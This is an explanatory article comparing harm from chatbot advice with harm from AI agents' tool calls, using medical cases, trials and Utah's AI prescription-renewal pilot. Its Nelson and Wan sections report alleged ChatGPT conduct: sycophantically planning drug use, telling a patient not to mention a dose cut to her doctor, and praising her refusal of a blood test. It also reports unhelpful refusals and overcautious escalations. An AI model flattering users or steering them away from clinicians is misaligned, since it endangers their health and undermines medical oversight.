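# Harm from what chatbots say and harm from what AI agents do

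## From words and tool calls to injury

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to what a person or another program sends it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A language model can contribute to an injury when a person believes its answer and acts on it, or when other software carries out its output directly, by sending a message, changing a record, placing an order or moving a robot arm. People got bad advice from books, neighbours and search engines long before chatbots existed, but software that acts on a model's output is newer, and it changes who could have prevented the injury.

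Medicine is a good example of both routes because many people already ask these systems health questions. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. West Health (2026) estimated from a survey of more than 5,500 adults that one in four adults, or over 66 million people, have used AI for health information or advice.

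### One question put to two systems

Amazon, which owns a pharmacy and a chain of clinics, lists "What allergy medications are safe with my current prescriptions?" as a question customers can ask its Health AI assistant. Suppose someone first asks a chatbot this question, meaning a language model whose output affects the world only through the person who reads or hears it. The chatbot replies with a paragraph recommending a tablet. Even if the recommendation is wrong, the reader has not taken anything yet and can choose to buy the tablet, ask a pharmacist, check the leaflet or ignore the advice.

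The same person then asks an agent the question. An agent is a language model connected to tools, and it can carry out steps towards a goal without a person performing each one. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

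The tools are ordinary pieces of software, and the model reaches them through tool calls. A tool call is structured output that software executes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the exchange in five steps. For the allergy question they would run roughly like this:

1. The pharmacy's application sends the model the question, along with a list of tools. One tool looks up the customer's prescriptions and another places an order.
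2. The model returns a tool call: the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as the product, the quantity and the delivery address.
3. The application runs the code behind that tool.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or makes another tool call.

By the end, the tablet is in the post, but the model has produced only text, as it did in the chat. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code has to run the operation, so a developer can always put a check between the model's output and the action. One such check is an approval step, which requires a person or a fixed rule to accept an agent's action before it takes effect. Triton AI's *Tool calling*, documentation from the University of California San Diego, tells developers to require the user's approval before an action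 changes data or sends information.

Amazon's product has a stronger check than that for prescriptions. Health AI can handle a renewal by sending a request to a clinician at One Medical, Amazon's clinic chain. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026), by October 2026 an Amazon Prime member could ask about a symptom, get a clinician's response and have a prescription delivered. Amazon also says the assistant directs customers to a human provider whenever it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. The clinician matters because that rule helps with uncertain answers but not with answers that are confident and wrong.

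Definitions of "agent" vary. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, emphasize planning and carrying out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition and describes an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This is technically a tool call, but it only retrieves information. When tracing injuries, the important question is whether the system has a tool that can change something outside the conversation. The same model can be used in a chat window or an ordering system, so "chatbot" and "agent" describe products more than they describe models.

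### The two chains

With text, the path to an injury runs:

output → belief or feeling → decision → act → injury

With a tool call it runs:

output → execution → change in the world → injury

In the chat about allergies, the error can injure the reader only if they find the paragraph convincing, decide to take the tablet and then take it. The tool call takes effect once the application accepts it, without anyone having to be convinced. Agents can also cause harm in other ways. Gabriel and colleagues warn that greater autonomy leaves more room for accidents from instructions that the user specified badly or the assistant misinterpreted. For example, an agent might order the right tablet for the wrong member of the household without having given any advice.

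The text and tool chains overlap. In the medicine example, someone still has to open the parcel and take a tablet, so the tool chain includes a human act, though the delivery may make that act more likely. An agent that controls a robot arm or a door lock can injure someone without that step. Text can also cause psychological injury without the reader deciding or doing anything further, because reading the words may be enough to cause distress.

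A chain can also be mixed, as when an agent sends a message to someone else. Suppose the pharmacy's agent wrongly emails a relative that the customer has stopped taking a heart medicine. Sending the email is a tool call. A text chain then starts when the relative reads it, and they may panic, drive over or call an ambulance. The relative is a third party, someone harmed who was not using the system, and may not know that a program wrote the message.

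### What counts as harm

Physical harm means injury to the body, including illness and death. Psychological harm is harder to define, and two published taxonomies take opposite approaches to it.

Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google, anticipated harms from what assistants might do. They put physical and psychological harms in one class, which covers physical integrity, mental health and well-being. Their examples include reinforcing a vulnerable user's distorted beliefs, encouraging unhealthy eating, persuading someone to take their own life, and spreading falsehoods about vaccines. The other four classes are privacy harms, economic harms, sociocultural and political harms, and "self-actualisation" harms, meaning obstacles to leading a fulfilling life. The list comes from a chapter about influence, so in all its examples the assistant causes harm by influencing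 what someone believes or does. The classes also fit harms from tool calls, but the list includes no examples of these, such as a mistaken order or an unlocked door.

For *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health conditions in 2024 and analysed 290 incidents from users' own accounts. They identified 19 kinds of AI behaviour, 21 kinds of negative impact and 15 kinds of personal context. They define psychological harm as "any negative impact on an individual's mental or emotional well-being". They count physical consequences among the impacts, such as when incorrect information contributed to thoughts of self-harm. About half of the incidents interfered with daily activities, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or more.

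Those percentages don't measure how often chatbots hurt people, since the survey admitted only people who had already had a bad experience. The definition of harm also covers everything from a passing insult to lasting depression, so any count of "harms" should state how severe they were. But the survey did find problems that experts might not predict. One respondent asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot declined without a proper explanation. A refusal (when a model declines a request, in words or by not making the tool call) is therefore not always harmless.

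### How many injuries to expect

A single product covers both chains:

expected injuries = conversations × chance of a dangerous output × chance that it is acted on × chance that the act injures

For an agent, "acted on" means that software executes the output. The numbers below are invented, to show how the product behaves.

| Invented example | Conversations | Dangerous outputs (1%) | Acted on or executed | Injuries (2% of those) |
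|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in a chat | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 10 |
| Agent, no approval step | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 120 |
| Agent with an approval step | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 12 |

The model is equally unreliable in all three rows. Only the third factor changes, raising the total from 10 injuries to 120 and then lowering it to 12. The last row assumes an approver who stops nine dangerous actions in ten, which is a demanding assumption. Anthropic notes that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. An approver who stops only half of the dangerous actions would leave 60 injuries.

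Using the same 1% for chat and agent is also a simplification, because *Mind the GAP* (2026) showed that models that refuse a harmful request in text may still attempt the forbidden tool call. Good figures for the third factor are scarce even for plain advice. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites an earlier KFF poll in which about 42% of those who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. That does not mean 42% acted on the advice, since some presumably ignored it. Much of the advice was also presumably fine.

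Each chance in the formula has to be the chance among the people who reached that step, because averages over everybody can mislead badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 10,000 people who receive a dangerous answer are ill or in distress. They act on it 41% of the time, and 10% of those who act come to harm. The other 9,000 act on it 1% of the time, and 1% of those who act come to harm. Across the whole group 5% act, as in the first row of the table. The expected injuries are 41 among the vulnerable and 0.9 among the rest, or about 42 in all. Multiplying the averages over all 10,000 people (5% and 1.9%) would give only 9.5. This matters in practice because Chandra and colleagues found that medical history, trauma and past struggles made the impact of bad interactions worse.

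The formula also counts a rash and a death as one injury each, because it includes only likelihood. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a function of both the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of the harm.

### Five questions for every case

In a chat, a person performs the last act, though the chatbot's share in it varies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted online. They classed the AI as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, according to who started the harmful behaviour and how deeply the chatbot was involved. With an agent, more parties could be said to have acted. The model wrote the tool call and an application ran it, but a developer chose the tools and a user may have switched off the approvals.

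**Who suffered the injury?** Users at least chose to consult the system and could look at its answer. A third party had neither opportunity.

People usually have less time to stop an agent's mistake than to reconsider a chatbot's bad advice, which they may think about for a minute or for weeks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarises the report's concern that autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops, but the longest 0.1% of stretches last over 45 minutes. New users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this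 as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for code. But monitoring can prevent harm only if a person notices the mistake before it does damage.

**Reversibility.** A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but nobody can take back a swallowed tablet. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications one call at a time. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, so the figures are weak evidence about medicine or the home.

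A chat transcript preserves the words but not how the reader interpreted them. Tool calls can leave a better record. In OpenAI's format, for example, each result includes a reference to the call that produced it. But the record may be split among several companies. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one session, or see a human review that happens later in a customer's own system.

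### What would have happened anyway

Any claim that an AI system caused an injury needs a comparison with what would have happened without the system. The product formula does not supply this counterfactual. Suppose that seven of the ten people injured by advice in the invented example would have found the same wrong tablet through a web search. The chatbot then added three injuries. If its answers also sent five other people to a doctor in time, and they would otherwise have stayed at home and come to harm, it prevented more injuries than it added. Research gives some support for both corrections. Chandra and colleagues found that existing mental health conditions often mediated or worsened people's experiences even when the AI behaved benignly, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that companion chatbots can help reduce suicidal thoughts. With large groups, researchers can compare users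 with similar non-users. In a single case, the counterfactual has to come from indirect evidence, such as what the person was doing before the conversations began, what other sources were available, and how closely the act followed the chatbot's words. Tool calls often make the first step easier to judge, because the parcel would not have been sent without the call, but the customer might still have ordered the same tablet by hand. Courts ask their own version of the question, under rules about causation that do not always match the statistical idea.

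## Drug advice that users followed: three cases

In the three cases below, ChatGPT could not order, dispense or withhold anything. A man replaced table salt with a toxic salt, a student took a sedative on top of other drugs, and a woman with epilepsy stopped taking her medicine. By their own or their families' account, all three read ChatGPT's answers before acting.

Doctors treated the man for three weeks, so his case has the best medical record of the three, but they never saw his chats. The chat logs survive from the two cases that ended in death, but much of what the public knows about those cases comes from parents who are suing OpenAI. Their account of why ChatGPT answered as it did is an allegation until a court tests it.

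### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 60-year-old man in Seattle who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He was paranoid, hallucinating and very thirsty, but afraid to drink water that other people offered him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he did not mention taking any medicines or supplements.

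A blood test gave the doctors their first clue. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025) gives the man's chloride level as 126 millimoles per litre, against a normal range of 98 to 108, and his anion gap as −21. The anion gap is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels, and it is normally above zero. His bicarbonate was 36, so a normal sodium level of 141 would produce this gap (141 − 126 − 36 = −21). A gap that far below zero suggests that the test counted something else as chloride. Here it was bromide, which is chemically similar, and the man's bromide level was roughly 230 times higher than the normal range.

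Bromide moves through the same channels in nerve cells as chloride and disrupts brain activity. Medicines containing it were once popular, and in the early 20th century it accounted for 8% of admissions to psychiatric hospitals. The man spent three weeks in hospital, where he tried to escape and the doctors held him against his will. They gave him an antipsychotic and restored his electrolytes, and he recovered.

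He explained only then that he had wanted a healthier alternative to table salt (sodium chloride). He said he had consulted ChatGPT and then used sodium bromide instead for three months. He had bought it online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

The diagnosis is secure, but the evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify the exchange, so nobody knows what the man typed or whether the answer carried a warning. In their case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe asking ChatGPT a similar question. The answer again included bromide but gave no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know.

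That retest makes the man's story plausible, and it suggests that ChatGPT failed by not asking what the substitute was for, as a pharmacist probably would have. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer could be chemically correct and still be dangerous as dietary advice. If the man had said that he was asking about food, the failure was worse, because ChatGPT had the context and still gave a wrong answer. Without the missing log, we can't tell whether he did.

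OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It also said its safety teams were working to reduce risks and train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. This man thought he was improving his diet, not treating a disease, so a general disclaimer would have been little use to him.

### Sam Nelson: from refusal to advice

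Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died on 31 May 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* cites a toxicology report that found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Xanax is a prescription benzodiazepine sedative, and kratom is a plant product that shops sell as a supplement. Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, later found about 18 months of questions about drugs in his chat logs. She and Angus Scott sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026.

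In the first published exchange on the subject, from November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT about kratom and said he didn't want to take too much by accident, according to DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose*. ChatGPT declined to give any guidance and told him to seek help from a healthcare professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don’t overdose then," and closed the tab.

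PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. In April 2024, ChatGPT was still refusing to give the son drug advice. The parents say this changed with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the following month with instructions to "inform – not influence" on subjects including drug use. By December 2024, ChatGPT was setting out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. In May 2025, it offered him plans for lowering his tolerance to kratom and recommended another addictive substance to ease the withdrawal.

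Nelson's first message is also the best argument for informing people. Someone who intends to take a drug anyway is probably safer knowing which combinations stop people breathing, and the refusal didn't include that information. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT later went well beyond facts about risk, planning his drug use with him and suggesting what to take next.

Nelson talked to ChatGPT about kratom and Xanax on the day he died. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him that mixing certain sedatives was "how people stop breathing", and later in the same conversation recommended Xanax for the nausea kratom was causing. He then described blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing. ChatGPT allegedly did not tell him to get medical help, and offered to troubleshoot further if the nausea continued.

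In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers states that ChatGPT recommended the combination without even a basic warning that it could be fatal. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint's own account of the earlier remark about breathing. The complaint suggests instead that ChatGPT stated the relevant fact and then failed to apply it in its advice, a problem that more medical knowledge might not have fixed.

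The parents offer several explanations for the drift:

- ChatGPT's memory feature recorded that Nelson had a severe substance use problem. PPC Land dates the first such note to June 2024. The parents say ChatGPT used it to personalise its drug advice when it should have sent him to professional help.
- GPT-4o was prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. When Nelson objected to a cautious answer, it allegedly backed down.
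- GPT-4o took only a limited stretch of earlier conversation into account when writing each reply, so old refusals and warnings dropped out of view.

The last of these might explain a change over many months. It is less convincing for the final day, when the warning and the recommendation came in the same session, unless that session had grown very long. The memory allegation is more troubling, because a system that had stored the fact of a user's addiction would have had the context that was perhaps missing in the bromide case.

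OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. In the same statement, reproduced in thevergetoday's *Openai chatgpt wrongful death overdose* (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care and that the company has kept strengthening ChatGPT's responses in acute situations with advice from mental health experts. These points are relevant to the risk for current users but don't address whether the earlier version contributed to Nelson's death.

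That question is hard to answer even with a full log. Nelson was interested in kratom before ChatGPT would discuss it, and he might have taken all three substances without it. The alleged Xanax recommendation is the strongest link because it was specific and came within hours of his death. Alcohol was also part of the fatal mixture, so it matters a great deal whether he had told ChatGPT he was drinking, or whether it asked.

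The parents want a court to require that ChatGPT always refuse questions about illicit drugs and automatically end conversations during a medical crisis. The refusal in November 2023 is a reason to doubt that the first remedy would work on its own. Ending a conversation with someone who is struggling to breathe would do little good unless ChatGPT first told them to call an ambulance.

### Bowen Wan: stopping an epilepsy drug

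Bowen Wan, 31, lived in Seattle and had severe epilepsy. A change of medicine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. She had worked as a software engineer at Amazon and had been on long-term sick leave since 2021. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, compared with Nelson's peak of about 1,400 a month.

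In November 2025 Amazon told Wan that it was cutting her job. She had until mid-February to find another or leave the United States, and she worried that her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech in interviews. 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times's investigation, says that Wan herself proposed a moderate cut in her dose and that ChatGPT called this reasonable and entirely achievable in her situation. As she asked more questions, ChatGPT drew up schedules with even lower doses.

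Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a plan that took her from her full daily dose to nothing in about 25 days, starting on 16 January 2026. She saw a doctor on 29 January. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had advised her beforehand not to mention the reduction. She declined a blood test for the drug, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for it.

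The official US label for lamotrigine calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, because stopping abruptly may bring on more seizures. The plan allowed 25 days, so its speed was not obviously the mistake. But the label is no guide to whether a particular patient should stop at all. Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, who directs a regional epilepsy centre at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that with her history he would not have considered even a reduction.

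The New York Times counted at least 158 times in the logs that she expressed worry about cutting the drug. ChatGPT sometimes advised her to consult a medical professional, but in many conversations it did not, including some in which she described disturbing symptoms. In early February she fell silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, possibly because of a seizure. She described the call to ChatGPT in Chinese the next day, and it told her not to worry too much about her health. In her last days it told her to stay at zero even if the day was hard.

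Wan died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. The low level supports the chat log's account of what she did, but it doesn't prove that the reduction killed her. People with epilepsy who take their medicine can also die suddenly, and she already had frequent seizures, which are a known risk. Still, stopping a drug that was preventing some of those seizures would be expected to raise the risk further. Her parents allege that it contributed to her death, not that it was the only cause.

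Wan had a neurologist and an appointment in the middle of the taper, so her case doesn't fit the common defence of medical chatbots that many users have no doctor to ask, though that is a serious point in general. If ChatGPT did advise her to keep quiet, that advice may have mattered more than the schedule itself, because it kept the plan from someone who could have objected. Unlike an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions, ChatGPT had no control over her prescription, so its advice could affect her treatment only through what she did with the tablets she had.

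OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and again said that an older version was involved. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died, and says newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. Her parents filed their suit on 27 October 2026, with claims including negligence and product liability. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the suit also alleges ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. As of late October, no court had ruled on the claims.

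The parents also claim that ChatGPT's safeguards are weaker in Chinese and that OpenAI failed to warn of this. Researchers can't tell from Wan's log alone whether the safeguards are weaker, because there is no English version of the conversation to compare it with. They could test this fairly easily by asking ChatGPT the same questions in both languages.

### How often does this happen?

More people are bringing similar claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, former pastor Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of going to hospital while he was developing blood clots in his lungs. Lawsuits and case reports cannot show how often chatbot advice causes harm, because they include only people who were harmed and whose stories reached a doctor, a lawyer or a journalist.

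These three cases come from an unknown but very large number of conversations. The Nelson complaint cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. If each of them asked one question and one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, ChatGPT would give more than 4,000 dangerous answers a day, while 99.99% of users would get a safe one. Three terrible cases are compatible with that rate, and also with rates a hundred times higher or lower.

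Early tests of medical chatbots measured only the quality of the answers, and the results were often favorable. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues that used 195 public health questions. Professional evaluators preferred the chatbot's responses and rated them higher for quality and empathy. The comparison did not cover what happened when patients acted on the answers.

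Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that middle step in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home.

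When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. The control group did as well as the people using the models at choosing what to do, and better at naming a condition.

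The transcripts show roughly where accuracy fell. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, so accuracy had already dropped from about 95% to about 70% before anyone had to judge the answer. Much of this drop was probably due to incomplete descriptions. In over half of a sample of 30 conversations, the participant's first message left out important details. Accuracy then halved because the models suggested several possibilities and people often did not pick the right one. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

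This trial is the best evidence on how well ordinary people use medical chatbots, and it partly shows whether chatbots help people who have no doctor. The control group had no doctor in the experiment either and mostly searched the web, as people without a doctor do. The participants who used chatbots did no better. But all the participants were acting out someone else's symptoms in a short exercise. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, and nobody in the trial spent months with a chatbot that remembered them. So the results help explain why a question went unasked, as perhaps in the bromide case, much better than they explain the drift that Nelson's and Wan's parents describe.

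OpenAI's reply about older models also applies here, since newer models have long surpassed GPT-4o and the other two. The newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in this trial could already name the condition when they had all the facts, so knowledge was not the main problem. A model that asked better questions could make a substantial difference. AMIE, a system that Tu and colleagues built specifically for diagnostic conversations, provides some evidence that this is possible. It performed strongly in 159 scenarios with trained actors as patients.

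### Measurements from 2026

Results on newer systems are mixed. The Nelson complaint cites a stress test of OpenAI's health product that collected 960 responses to 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. According to PPC Land, the system missed high-risk emergencies, including respiratory failure, in more than half of the acute cases. Clinicians supplied the facts, so the errors can't be blamed on users forgetting to mention something. The result fits the Oxford trial, where models on their own were much better at naming a condition than at judging what to do about it. But this summary of the stress test comes from people suing OpenAI.

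*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower task and found far less harm. It used records from 320 real patients leaving hospital. One language model, the educator, explained the discharge instructions to another, which played the patient with a set personality, education and memory. Each of eight models played the educator five times per case, for 12,800 conversations in total. Another model split the educator's words into single claims and judged whether each one matched the patient's discharge note and whether it was medically sound.

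Harmful claims therefore fall into distinct groups, depending on what was in the note:

| Type of harmful claim | What the note contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed harm | The same dangerous instruction | The model faithfully repeats a doctor's error |
| Wrong instruction (self-generated) | Something that contradicts the claim | The model gives five times the dose in the note |
| Unsafe advice (self-generated) | Nothing on the point | The model suggests ibuprofen to a patient on blood thinners |

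The model may not have caused the harm from a relayed error, because the error was already in the note and the patient might well have followed it without any AI. The model still failed to catch it. A self-generated error adds a danger that was not in the note. The reported rates cover only self-generated errors.

GPT-5.5, the safest model overall, gave unsafe advice in 0.01% of claims and wrong instructions in 0.02%. For MedGemma-4b, a small model adapted for medicine, the rates were about 1.1% and 2%. A hospital or app developer can evidently change the risk a hundredfold by its choice of model.

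The very low figures need some caution because they depend on the judge. Jang and colleagues had three physicians check 80 claims. The physicians found harm in 17 of the 35 claims the judge had flagged as harmful and in 4 of the 30 it had passed as appropriate. The published rates could still be too low, even though the study concludes that the judge over-calls harm and that the rates therefore lean towards an upper bound. The judge flagged only about three in every 10,000 of GPT-5.5's claims, so if even 1% of the rest were harmful, it would have missed around 100 for every three it flagged. Thirty claims from eight models are far too few to estimate the share of passed claims that are harmful, but they give no reason to treat the published rates as a ceiling.

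The audit also counts only what the model told the patient, so it misses any warning the model left out. GPT-5.5 covered about 70% of the topics on a weighted checklist, although some of the gap comes from questions about procedures that many patients never had. The simulated patients scored 0.80 on a comprehension test when they had a neutral personality and 0.53 when they were distrustful. Real patients may do worse still. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated users performed better than the people had and predicted people's performance poorly.

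The conditions were also much safer than those in the three cases. The study excluded patients with a recorded psychiatric diagnosis, and every educator model started with the patient's discharge note. The models' instructions were not to change anyone's treatment and to refer questions that went beyond the note to the patient's doctor. A chatbot that followed those instructions would not have written Bowen Wan a schedule for stopping her medicine.

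## An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 a New York start-up called Doctronic began using an AI system to renew some prescriptions for patients in Utah. Unlike ChatGPT in the cases above, Doctronic's system can send a renewal to a pharmacy, which makes it an agent. The list of drugs it can renew does not include Xanax or lamotrigine, the prescription drugs in the Nelson and Wan cases.

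Utah normally lets only licensed prescribers renew a prescription. In 2024 its legislature created an office that can suspend such rules for a company while it tests an AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against a clinician who only serves as the named prescriber. A renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it. Injured patients keep their right to sue. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan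 to intervene.

### From the request to the pharmacy

Under the agreement, a request runs as follows:

1. Doctronic tells the patient that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. The patient confirms that they live in Utah and creates an account, and an outside service verifies their identity.
2. The patient chooses a drug from the list and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
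3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The AI interviews the patient about the exact drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and blood tests, allergies, and symptoms.
5. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
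6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician before handing anything over.

The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The service costs $4 per renewal.

A lot depends on the interview, because pharmacy records show what a patient has collected but not how they are doing. The interaction check can include a supplement bought in a shop only if the patient mentions it, because Surescripts won't list it. Doctors face this problem too. The man with bromide poisoning at first told the hospital nothing about what he was taking.

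The list has 192 entries, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives, melatonin and vitamin E. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and the list leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that it includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both need blood tests to be used safely.

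### How physician review loosens

In the first stage of the pilot, a physician's approval is an approval step in the full sense, since nothing reaches the pharmacy without it. The agreement then relaxes this:

| Patients covered | When a physician looks | What the review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | The wrong renewal itself |
| Next 1,000 | Afterwards, for every renewal | Later doses, if the physician acts quickly |
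| Everyone after that | Monthly, for 5–10% of renewals | Mostly similar errors in future |

Published accounts differ on whether the 250 refers to patients or decisions. The agreement refers to patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The state's list has nine drug classes, so on that reading physicians might review 2,250 decisions in advance. The state can amend the agreement in writing, which may explain the difference.

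Having physicians check too few renewals early on would matter most for the riskier drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the whole list, only six or seven would be taking one of its five drugs against blood clots, so physicians would have seen very few of those renewals before the AI began sending them unchecked. Once sampling starts, any single wrong renewal has only a 5–10% chance of being seen by a physician.

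From the second stage on, the pharmacist is usually the last professional who can stop a wrong renewal in time. Pharmacists may know the patient and can see what else their pharmacy has dispensed, but they presumably won't see the interview or any laboratory results. Doctronic is due to start tracking how often pharmacists escalate only in the second stage, so there is no evidence yet on how well this safeguard works.

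### What the first results measure

In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

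Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72, and the first physician would have held back six or seven of those. The AI escalated the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Escalating too often is a better error here than renewing too often, because an escalated patient still sees a doctor.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that this figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. Doctors disagree with each other, so 91% may understate the AI's accuracy. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate. To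 find out how many approvals a second physician would have questioned, Doctronic would have to get a second opinion on a random sample of those too.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI didn't ask about it, the physician could agree with a wrong renewal.

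The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, or about a quarter. That is far below 72%, so the two figures presumably have different denominators. Many people may have dropped out at the identity check, or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, before the AI reached a recommendation. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 renewals. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600, they make up at least 2.2%, close to the 3% implied by the company's own figure.

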